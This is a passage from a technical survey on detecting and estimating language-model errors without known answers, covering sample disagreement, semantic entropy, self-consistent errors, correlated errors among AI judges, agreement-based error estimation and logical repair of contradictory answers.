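But a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer hidden errors. Suppose disagreement flags 54 of 100 faulty tasks. A higher temperature causes errors in 50 more tasks, and disagreement flags all of them. The detection rate rises from 54% to 69%, but the same 46 faulty tasks remain unflagged. A tester would have to compare the number of unflagged faulty tasks at each setting to know whether the higher temperature exposed old errors or added new ones.

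Adding test inputs had less effect. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised the detection rate from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval. Inputs that miss the faulty part therefore seem to explain only some of the undetected faults, at least with this way of generating inputs.

### Repeated errors in answers to questions

Two programs disagree when their outputs differ, but two written answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling several answers to a question and grouping those with the same meaning. They put two answers in the same group if a language model judged that each implied the other.

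*Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, it is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

The semantic entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.03 for the model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia half the time, Melbourne 30% of the time and Canberra 20% of the time. It is 0 if every answer is Canberra, and also if every answer is Sydney.

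The researchers tested the method on five sets of questions with six models of the time, using ten answers per question. The average AUROC was 0.79, so a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time. The same calculation based on exact wording instead of meaning scored 0.69. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling. They explicitly exclude systematic errors, such as those a model learned from common misconceptions in its training data. The method's good average performance suggested to them that varying errors were a principal kind of error in the models they tested.

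*Too Consistent to Detect* tested the method on the errors it excludes. The researchers recorded each model's most likely answer to a question, then sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "stubborn hallucinations" for much the same errors.

The researchers compared several detection methods on four models and two sets of questions. In one test, all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors, and in the other, all the wrong answers varied.

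| Method | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy partly follows from selecting only errors that all the samples repeat, since a method that measures variation can't detect them. An AUROC below 0.5 is also to be expected, because some right answers vary and so look less reliable than the selected errors. The decline in the other methods is more informative, since they don't measure variation between samples. The classifier did best, but training it requires questions with known answers.

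The number of errors of this kind depends heavily on the questions. Ganesh and colleagues compared TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with Med-HALT, a medical test. They changed the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer, such as shuffling the options, and counted the questions on which a model's choice ever changed.

GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, changed its choice between prompts on 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 52% of the Med-HALT questions. Its average accuracy was 20% on TruthfulQA and 29% on Med-HALT. On TruthfulQA, it gave the same choice under every prompt for 77% of questions. It can have been right under every prompt on at most 20% of questions, because its average accuracy would otherwise be higher. It was therefore wrong under every prompt on at least 57% of questions, so the check missed at least seven in ten of its errors.

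The same calculation for Med-HALT gives hidden errors on at least 19% of the questions, or about a quarter of the errors. A tester who measured the share of hidden errors on one test and applied it to the other would have been badly misled.

### Whether stronger models repeat their errors more

*Too Consistent to Detect* tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that self-consistent errors don't become rarer in larger models. Errors that varied between samples did become much rarer, so repeated sampling exposes a smaller share of the larger models' errors on these questions.

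In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern. They asked each question at least 30 times and split the error into *bias*, the error in the model's average answer, and *variance*, the error from answers differing between attempts. Without an answer key, repeated sampling can reveal the variance but not the bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions. They sorted the questions by difficulty, using the length of the largest model's reasoning as the measure. As the models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, although they describe the rise as noisy.

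The two studies agree that on easy questions, repetition fails to expose a larger share of the error in larger models. They measure different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree on how fast consistent errors disappear. Hägele and colleagues found that bias fell with size at every level of difficulty. But if a smaller model gives a wrong answer 12 times out of 16 and a larger one gives it all 16 times, that question is a new self-consistent error. Such cases can replace the self-consistent errors that the larger model corrects, so the total may stay level even as the average bias over all questions falls.

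Hägele and colleagues also found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even across attempts at the same question. Repeated sampling may therefore expose a larger share of the errors in long tasks than in short factual questions.

Long tasks still produce many repeated errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps. Agents answered correctly 82–87% of the time on tasks where their runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% of the time where they followed at least four. But much of that difference came from task difficulty. On hard tasks, the researchers found 61 cases where a model acted consistently, and automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. The researchers judged about 70% of those 52 to be genuine errors.

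*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an agent's answers. The agent was usually right on 62 of 94 questions. On 21 of the other 32, it gave the same answer in at least 60% of its runs but was right in at most 20%. A user who took a clear majority as a sign of correctness would have accepted a wrong answer to each of these 21 questions.

Developers can also make a system more consistent without removing its bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to get a single answer. Each time they doubled the number of attempts, the variance halved, as theory predicts, but the bias did not change. The averaged answers were more accurate, but a larger share of the remaining error was bias.

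### AI judges and the order of the options

Researchers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. The order of the responses shouldn't matter, so a tester can swap them and see whether the judge still prefers the same one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 was the only judge that gave consistent verdicts in more than 60% of cases.

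If one of the two responses is better and the judge must pick one, the test works like asking a question and its negation, so a judge that changes its preference is wrong exactly once.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports results for judges on LLMBar, a test in which the better response is known. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed its preference in 32% of comparisons when the order of the responses was swapped, so its error rate had to be at least 16%. Its accuracy was 46%, which means its actual error rate was 54%. If that accuracy is an average over both orders, the judge preferred the worse response both times in 38% of comparisons. If the accuracy is for one order only, the judge did so in at least 22%, because reversed preferences can account for at most 32 of the 54 percentage points.

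A judge that prefers longer responses can pick the wrong one in both orders, because swapping two responses doesn't change their lengths. The same study tested for this preference by padding responses with harmless filler. It measured a length bias of 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for several releases of MiniMax, a stronger model. The MiniMax judges also changed their preference less often after a swap, in 12–15% of comparisons.

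Repeating the question helped very little. The majority verdict of five runs of Qwen3-1.7B was right 48% of the time, compared with 46% for a single run. The correlation between the errors of different runs was above 0.94, so a judge that was wrong once was usually wrong again.

Order swaps may also correct less in newer judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but did find it in all eight typed decision models, which return a probability with each verdict. The lack of bias in the language-model judges is compatible with the MiniMax judges' reversals, because a judge can change its verdict at random without favouring either position.

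The researchers averaged the probabilities from both orders to remove position bias. The result is the same whichever response comes first, so it will pass every order-swap test. It can still be wrong if the judge prefers the worse response for a reason unrelated to order.

### Repeated sampling compared with related questions

Repeated sampling exposes an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer to the same question. A related question can expose an error that the model makes every time, if the model gets the related question right. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a *semantic illusion* if the model can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training.

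Suppose a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, but says that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra. Asking the first question a hundred times would reveal nothing, but comparing its answer with the second reveals an error. To see the error, the tester needs to know that parliament meets in the capital, and this rule has exceptions, such as the Dutch parliament, which meets in The Hague although the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam.

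Rewording a question reveals inconsistencies that repeating it misses, as Fluri and colleagues found with forecasting questions. But a method that finds more inconsistencies isn't necessarily better at predicting whether a particular answer is wrong, because the error may be in the answer to the related question.

Suppose a tester wants to know which of 1,000 yes-or-no answers are wrong and checks each against the answer to a harder related question. The system gets 50 of the original questions and 200 of the related ones wrong, including 10 pairs in which both are wrong. 230 pairs fail the check, but the original answer is wrong in only 40 of them, or 17%. A pass is more informative, since only 10 of the 770 original answers that pass are wrong, or 1.3% compared with 5% overall.

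If both answers are wrong in 40 pairs instead of 10, the check becomes almost useless, because the original answer is wrong in 5.9% of the failed pairs and 4.8% of the passed ones. A related question is therefore most useful when it is easy for the system and the system is unlikely to get both questions wrong for the same reason.

In repeated sampling, the tester asks the same question every time, so there is no paired question that could be harder. The tester also needs no rule connecting different questions and can score each answer by how often it appears.

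A fair comparison would use both methods on the same answers with the same number of model calls. The experiments by Ganesh and colleagues come close, although they changed the form of the prompt instead of asking logically related questions. They found that existing methods of detecting errors mostly predicted whether an answer would stay the same under different prompts, not whether it was correct. This suggests that changing the form of a question and measuring the model's uncertainty expose many of the same errors. The experiments don't show whether asking questions with different content would detect errors better.

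Farquhar and colleagues tested biographies written by GPT-4. They extracted 150 factual claims about 21 people and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. The average entropy across a claim's questions predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true. But the method used both new questions and repeated sampling, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

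## Estimating the full error rate from disagreement

An error floor can be far below the true error rate because it leaves out hidden errors. To estimate the full rate without knowing the correct answers, a tester must assume something about how the errors are distributed.

Suppose a tester asks a system 1,000 yes-or-no questions twice each and gets different answers to 180 of them. Assume that the questions are equally difficult, so the system has the same probability $e$ of getting any of them wrong, and that the two answers to a question are independent. The answers differ if the first is wrong and the second right, or the other way round, so

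$$\text{disagreement}=2e(1-e).$$

This equals 18% whether $e$ is 10% or 90%. Swapping right and wrong answers leaves the disagreements unchanged, so disagreement alone can't distinguish an error rate of $e$ from one of $1-e$.

To settle on 10%, the tester has to assume the system does better than chance. This is usually safe, but the judge model Qwen3-1.7B was right only 46% of the time. Testing the system on a few questions with known answers would help, since a system with a 10% error rate gets at least three of five questions wrong less than 1% of the time.

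The assumption of equal difficulty is harder to defend. Suppose the system always answers 640 of the questions correctly and guesses on the other 360. Two guesses at the same question differ half the time, so disagreement is again 18%, but the error rate is now 18%. If the system instead gets 100 of those 640 wrong every time, the error rate rises to 28% and disagreement is still 18%. For a given error rate, disagreement is highest when all the questions are equally difficult. With independent answers, a disagreement of 18% therefore fits any error rate from 10% to 90%.

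### Disagreement between two training runs

In image recognition, the disagreement rate can sometimes serve as the error estimate without correction. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of neural networks on separate sets of images and found that the two networks disagreed about as often as each one was wrong. As with generated programs, the disagreement rate could have been anything from zero to twice the error rate.

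In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that disagreement matched error nearly as closely when both networks learned from the same images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, networks that differed only in their random starting values had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. When the training images differed as well, the error was 33.6% and the disagreement 34.8%.

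They attribute the match to calibration. If you train the same network many times, some share of the runs will give each answer. Disagreement and error match on average if these shares are calibrated in the same sense as forecasts.

Suppose the only categories are cats and dogs, and consider the images that 70% of runs label as cats. Two runs disagree on $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$, or 42%, of these images. If the shares are calibrated, 70% of these images show cats, and 30% of runs get those wrong. The other 30% show dogs, and 70% of runs get those wrong. The error rate is therefore $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7$, which is also 42%.

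Under this assumption, a disagreement rate of 18% means an error rate of 18%, whereas assuming equal difficulty gave 10%. The two assumptions are incompatible. If a system has a 10% chance of error on every question, its most common answer to each question is always correct, but it gives that answer only 90% of the time, so it is less certain than it should be.

The match between disagreement and error rates can fail on unfamiliar material. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on image styles they had not been trained on. For networks pretrained on a large general image collection, the match was approximate for most pairs of training and test styles. It failed when these networks were then trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and when they were trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

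A tester also needs correct answers to check whether the shares are calibrated, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge would defeat the purpose. Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the approach circular for this reason in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased, and worsened further on images from a different source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so calibration doesn't fully explain the pattern.

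The disagreement rate among repeated samples from a language model doesn't necessarily match the model's error rate. In Valentin and colleagues' tests on MBPP, the mean disagreement was 12% but the mean error was 30%.

### Three systems with independent errors

A tester with three different systems can estimate all their error rates from how often each pair agrees. The method assumes that the systems make errors independently, meaning that one system's error on a question doesn't make another's more or less likely.

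Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates of two systems on yes-or-no questions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{12}=(1-e_1)(1-e_2)+e_1e_2.$$

Doubling this and subtracting one gives

$$2a_{12}-1=(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

Suppose the first and second systems agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third leaves only the first system's error rate:

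$$(1-2e_1)^2=\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}=0.64.$$

So $1-2e_1$ is either 0.8, which gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for the three systems, or −0.8, which gives 90%, 80% and 70%. If the tester assumes that one of the systems beats chance, the agreement rates determine all three error rates.

The estimates are sensitive to sampling error. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the 62% figure is about 1.5 percentage points. If chance had lowered it to 60.5%, the estimate for the first system would have been 7.2% instead of 10%.

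### From medical diagnosis to machine learning

Statisticians developed this kind of estimation for medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated doctors' error rates without knowing the correct assessments of their patients. Their model allows for a doctor who misses illnesses more often than he diagnoses them in healthy patients. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) describes how the model treats the true answers as unknowns and estimates them along with each person's pattern of errors. The calculation can start by using the majority's answer for each patient to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then uses those rates to re-estimate the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

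With three doctors and yes-or-no answers, this model has seven unknowns: two error rates for each doctor and the share of patients who are ill. The eight possible combinations of answers give seven independent frequencies, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two medical tests are enough to estimate error rates if researchers use both on two populations with different rates of illness. That gives six independent frequencies for six unknowns. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) sets out the assumptions behind such methods. Each test must have the same accuracy in every population, and the results must be independent once we know whether the patient is ill.

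Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) brought agreement rates to machine learning. If $e_{12}$ is the share of yes-or-no questions that two systems both get wrong, then

$$a_{12}=1-e_1-e_2+2e_{12}.$$

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. Independence is what allows a tester to replace the unknown $e_{12}$ with $e_1e_2$.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* continues that work by adding logical constraints between questions, such as the rule that every cat is an animal. The method outperformed the alternatives tested in the experiments, and the researchers attribute part of the gain to the constraints.

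Researchers still use the independence assumption to correct evaluations. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests automatic judges against labels from a language model, then corrects for the model's disagreements with people. If a judge matches 90% of the model's labels, and the model's labels match people's 95% of the time, the judge's estimated accuracy against people is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05$, or 86%. If the judge and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the true accuracy is lower.

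### When the systems fail together

Suppose the three systems with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% now all give the same wrong answer on a tenth of all questions and behave as before on the rest. Their true error rates rise to 19%, 28% and 37%. The shared failures count as agreement, so the pairwise agreement rates also rise, to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%.

| | True error rate | Estimate from agreement |
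|---|---|---|
| First system | 19% | 9.6% |
| Second system | 28% | 17.1% |
| Third system | 37% | 26.0% |

Every system has become less accurate, yet every estimate is lower than before.

Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish a shared blind spot from a set of easy questions, so a tester needs other evidence. If all three systems had been right on that tenth of the questions, they would have agreed exactly as often, but their true error rates would have been 9%, 18% and 27%, close to the estimates.

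The method can fail even when the systems share no misconception. If three systems guess separately on the same 36% of questions and always get the others right, each pair agrees 82% of the time. The method then estimates each system's error rate at 10%, but the true rate is 18%. Human experts can show the same effect. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), 44 of 45 pairs of experts disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were independent. The study notes that questions hard for everyone could produce this pattern, so it compares the experts on questions of similar difficulty.

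Sometimes the answers show that the assumption is false. If one system agrees with each of two others on 90% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 80%, the formula gives the first system an impossible error rate of −1.6%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses impossible solutions to reject groups of systems as too correlated, but finds that this test can miss slight correlations.

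A fourth system allows another test. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) compares the results from all four groups of three. Suppose we add a system that shares the blind spot and has a 40% error rate on the other questions. The three groups that include the first system give estimates of 9.6%, 10.5% and 12.9% for its error rate. The mismatch shows that an assumption is wrong, but averaging the estimates wouldn't help, because all three are far below the true rate of 19%. If the four systems were equally accurate, the estimates would be identical and the comparison wouldn't reveal the wrong assumption.

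### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common.

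These figures show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the three-system method for yes-or-no questions depends on how often they are wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two responses is better. Their error correlation is 0 if two judges' errors are independent and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of comparisons from RewardBench, a test with known answers. Their error correlation averaged 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Five smaller models with public weights were right 66% of the time on average and had a correlation of 0.20.

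A correlation of $\rho$ between two systems' errors adds $4\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)e_2(1-e_2)}$ to $2a_{12}-1$. The table shows the estimates the three-system method would produce, calculated from this formula and the average figures from RewardBench.

| Judges | True error rate | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three frontier judges | 8% | 3.4% |
| Three open-weight judges | 34% | 23% |
| One frontier judge, estimated with two open-weight judges | 8% | 21% |

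The last row shows that correlated errors can also make an estimate too high. The two open-weight judges share errors, so they agree with each other more often than independent judges of the same accuracy would. The method therefore overestimates their accuracy and counts too many of their disagreements with the frontier judge as that judge's errors. This happens even though the error correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. Without knowing the correlations, a tester can't treat the result as either a minimum or a maximum.

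In larger panels, unanimous mistakes are much more common than they would be if the judges erred independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language-model judges were all wrong on 51 questions (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. All nine were correct on 29% of questions. About half the wrong labels in the unanimous failures were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all questions.

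Models can agree with one another more than they agree with the truth. This can't happen on yes-or-no questions if two systems beat chance and err independently, because each would agree with the truth at least as often as with the other. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models diagnose why students had gone wrong in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76–0.78 with one another and only 0.52–0.60 with the human reference. The paper interprets this gap as a sign of shared bias.

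### Whether correlation rises with capability

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Evaluations that used a strong model's answers as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models by marking wrong answers as correct whenever the strong model had made the same mistake.

Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern on RewardBench, but it was less clear on a second set of comparisons, about safety. There, three Gemini models were no more accurate than the open-weight judges and had a similar error correlation (0.32 against 0.29). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.60 although they were right only 71% of the time, so accuracy alone does not determine how many errors models share.

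The cause of the error correlation is also uncertain. On RewardBench, errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between models from the same company. Adjusting for each question's difficulty for the open-weight judges made almost no difference. Hossain and colleagues tested reinforcement learning as a possible cause, but training small judges with it slightly lowered the correlation.

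Mistakes in the answer key might contribute to the correlation between judges' errors, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same questions. When Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among open-weight judges hardly changed. But those judges made so many mistakes that faulty labels would affect their correlation less than that of judges with an 8% error rate.

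Different kinds of systems don't necessarily make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built to return probabilities for a fixed set of options. Switching to each company's more capable version did not remove the correlation.

### Limits that do not assume independence

Without the independence assumption, the agreement rates of three systems are consistent with any error rate from 0% to 100% for a given system. They still set a minimum for the group's average error rate. In the example with the shared blind spot, the systems are not unanimous on 44.1% of questions, and at least one is wrong on each of those. Their average error rate is therefore at least a third of 44.1%, or 14.7%, compared with a true average of 28%.

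*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) calculates every set of scores that fits the observed answers. If a system labels four of ten items "a" and six "b", it may have got zero to four of the first group right and zero to six of the second, which gives 35 possible results. Comparing systems can rule out some combinations of results, and the calculation does not require their errors to be independent.

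He uses this to test whether two judges could both meet a required accuracy. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses, labelling each pair A, B or a tie. The panel chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. Suppose both judges had correctly identified more than a share $x$ of the true A's, of the true B's and of the true ties. Since GPT-4 chose A only four times, there must be fewer than $4/x$ true A's. By the same reasoning, there are fewer than $10/x$ true B's and $3/x$ true ties. The three groups make up all 25 pairs, so

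$$25<\frac{4+10+3}{x}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad x<0.68.$$

At least one judge must have been less than 68% accurate on at least one label. Corrada-Emmanuel sets this threshold at 46%, but these totals don't support that figure. If the correct answers were 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties, both judges could have been right on at least two-thirds of the items with each label. Even 46% would be far above GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties, which he puts at about 14%, using human experts' votes as the key.

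Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that the test can't show which judge fell short, because that may depend on which answers are assumed to be correct. It also can't detect mistakes that both judges share. Comparing their answers question by question can reveal more than comparing their totals, since two judges may choose each label equally often yet disagree on every question.

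*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) also drops the independence assumption and relies on outside evidence of accuracy instead. Suppose labelled examples show that a model correctly identifies at least 90% of true yeses and 90% of true noes. If it answers "yes" to 30% of new questions of the same kind, the true share of yeses must be between 22% and 33%. This range doesn't require asking more models, but the accuracy figures must hold for the new questions.

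The most direct solution is to find the correct answers to a random sample of the questions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that methods using such samples rely on how the sample was drawn and need no assumption about how the model errs. In the blind-spot example, the first system's error rate estimated from the agreement rates was 9.6%. If a tester checked 200 random answers and found 38 wrong, the estimate would be 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 24%.

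## Finding the wrong answer by logic and confidence

Suppose a model answers "yes" both when asked whether 1,763 is prime and when asked whether it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. It also answers "yes" to both questions about 1,759. Exactly one answer in each pair is wrong. Since 1,763 is 41 × 43 and 1,759 is prime, the first answer is wrong for 1,763 and the second is wrong for 1,759.

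A tester who knows only the two answers, and that exactly one of them is true, has the same information whichever answer is wrong. Any method that uses only this information must pick the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. This applies to every contradictory pair of yes-or-no answers. To choose between them, the tester needs evidence that favors one answer over the other, such as a third answer or a difference in reliability.

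### Conflict sets

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model that answered "yes" both when asked whether a pine is a plant and when asked whether it is a vertebrate. Nothing is both, so at least one answer is wrong. The model also answered that a pine is a tree, and every tree is a plant.

A *conflict set* is a group of answers that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were left out. The pine answers contain two conflict sets, "plant" with "vertebrate" and "tree" with "vertebrate". Each must contain a wrong answer, so either "vertebrate" is wrong, which explains both conflicts, or "plant" and "tree" are both wrong. Without the answer about trees, "plant" and "vertebrate" were equally suspect, but now the first explanation needs one error and the second needs two.

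In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) developed this method for finding faulty parts in a machine. He proved that the possible explanations of a fault are exactly the sets that contain at least one part from every conflict set and no unnecessary parts. If we assume that the parts in such a set are broken and the rest work, the machine's behaviour no longer contradicts its design. To apply the method to answers, we replace "this part works" with "this answer is true".

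One of his examples is a circuit with five components that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but it outputs the reverse. Components X1 and X2 produce the sum digit, so they form one conflict set. X1 also affects the carry through A2 and O1, so these three form the other. There are three explanations: X1 alone is faulty, X2 and A2 are both faulty, or X2 and O1 are both faulty.

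Reiter's algorithm finds the explanations by building a tree. For the pine, it works as follows:

1. Take any conflict set, such as "plant" and "vertebrate", and start a branch for each answer in it.
2. On each branch, look for a conflict set that contains none of the answers chosen so far. The "vertebrate" branch has none left, so "vertebrate" alone is an explanation.
3. The "plant" branch still has "tree" with "vertebrate", so split it again. Choosing "tree" gives the explanation "plant and tree". Choosing "vertebrate" adds nothing, because "vertebrate" is already an explanation by itself.

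The algorithm completes each level of the tree before starting the next, so it finds explanations with fewer errors first. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that the published version can miss some explanations, and they corrected it.

The conflict sets are not always the same as the failed checks. In the earlier example, four wordings of one question got the answers yes, yes, no and no, and comparing neighbouring answers produces only one failure. But all four wordings have the same correct answer, so each "yes" conflicts with each "no", which gives four conflict sets. These have two explanations: both "yes" answers are wrong, or both "no" answers are. These are also the two minimal repairs.

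A conflict set can have more than two members. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives the example of three statements about a train: it arrives at either 8 or 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three.

Song and colleagues also tested whether models can identify which answers in a set don't fit the others. For example, two answers might describe a desk as brown and a third might describe it as pink. In 92% of cases, a small model trained for the task identified exactly the answers that didn't fit, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 71% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. But an answer that doesn't fit the others may still be correct, since the desk could be pink.

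Logic can prove a particular answer wrong only when that answer breaks a rule by itself, which makes it a conflict set on its own. Otherwise, logic leaves several explanations. Under Reiter's method, the explanation with the fewest errors isn't necessarily the true one, and both "vertebrate" and "plant and tree" meet his definition of an explanation. To prefer "vertebrate", the tester has to assume something about how likely errors are.

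### Adding error rates

Suppose earlier tests showed that the model gets 30% of questions about primes wrong and 10% of questions about products, and that errors on the two kinds of question are independent. It now contradicts itself about a new number. Either the first answer is wrong and the second right, which has a prior probability of $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$, or the reverse, with a probability of $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$. The contradiction rules out everything else. The probability that the first answer is the wrong one is therefore

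$$\frac{e_1(1-e_2)}{e_1(1-e_2)+(1-e_1)e_2}=\frac{0.27}{0.27+0.07}=79\%.$$

This is the answer's *posterior blame*, the probability that it is wrong given the violation. The violation raises the first answer's probability of error from 30% to 79% and the second's from 10% to 21%. A tester who always rejects the less reliable answer will therefore reject a correct answer in about a fifth of such cases. Whenever the two error rates are equal, the formula gives 50% for each answer.

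The same calculation shows how much the third answer about the pine helps. Suppose each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. With only "plant" and "vertebrate", the probability that "vertebrate" is wrong is 53%, slightly above half because something can be neither a plant nor a vertebrate, so both answers may be wrong. Adding the third answer, "tree", raises this probability to 91%.

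### Weighted maximum satisfiability

With many answers and rules, listing every possible explanation becomes impractical. *Weighted maximum satisfiability*, or weighted MaxSAT, looks for the best one directly. It keeps the most trusted answers that the rules allow:

1. Turn each question into a statement that is true or false, such as "a pine is a tree".
2. Give the model's answer to each question a weight, which is the cost of changing that answer.
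3. Write each rule as a choice between alternatives. "Every tree is a plant" becomes "it is not a tree, or it is a plant". A rule without exceptions gets an infinite weight, and a rule of thumb gets a finite one.
4. Have a solver find the true-or-false values with the lowest total cost, counting every changed answer and every broken rule.
5. Compare these values with the model's answers. The ones that differ are the suspects.

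The best weight for an answer with error rate $e$ is $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, the logarithm of the odds that it is right. If errors are independent, each wrong answer multiplies the probability of a combination of right and wrong answers by $e/(1-e)$, relative to the case in which every answer is right. This subtracts the answer's weight from the log probability, so the repair with the lowest total weight is also the most probable explanation.

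Suppose the model is 90% sure that a pine is a plant, 95% sure that it is a vertebrate and 80% sure that it is a tree, and that these figures are accurate. The weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The rules allow four explanations.

| Wrong answers | Cost | Probability given the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate | 2.94 | 55% |
| Plant and tree | 3.58 | 29% |
| Vertebrate and tree | 4.33 | 14% |
| All three | 6.53 | 2% |

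The solver changes "vertebrate", even though the model gave it higher confidence than either other answer, because keeping it would mean changing both of the others. Adding up the rows that contain each answer gives its posterior blame, the probability that it is wrong, which is 71% for "vertebrate", 45% for "tree" and 31% for "plant". These add up to more than 100% because several answers can be wrong at once. A solver that returns only the best repair doesn't show the 29% chance that "vertebrate" was right.

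The choice of weights can change the result. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues used the model's confidence, multiplied by a constant, as the weight, so even an answer with 50% confidence has some weight. Suppose a violation means that either one answer with 95% confidence is wrong or two answers with 60% confidence are both wrong. With confidence as the weight, the two answers total 1.2, which is more than 0.95, so the solver would change the 95% answer. With log-odds as the weight, the two answers total only 0.81, compared with 2.94 for the 95% answer, so the solver would change the two. If the confidences are accurate and the errors are independent, changing the two is right 89% of the time.

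### BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers built three systems that repaired a language model's answers in this way without retraining the model. The models they used were much weaker than current ones, but the experiments show how the choice of rules affects the result.

BeliefBank used 2,612 rules about animals and plants. The researchers took the rules from existing databases and checked the implications by hand. A question-answering model called Macaw judged 12,525 statements about 85 kinds of animal and plant, such as "a poodle is a dog". The researchers used 1,072 further statements with known answers to set the rules' weights.

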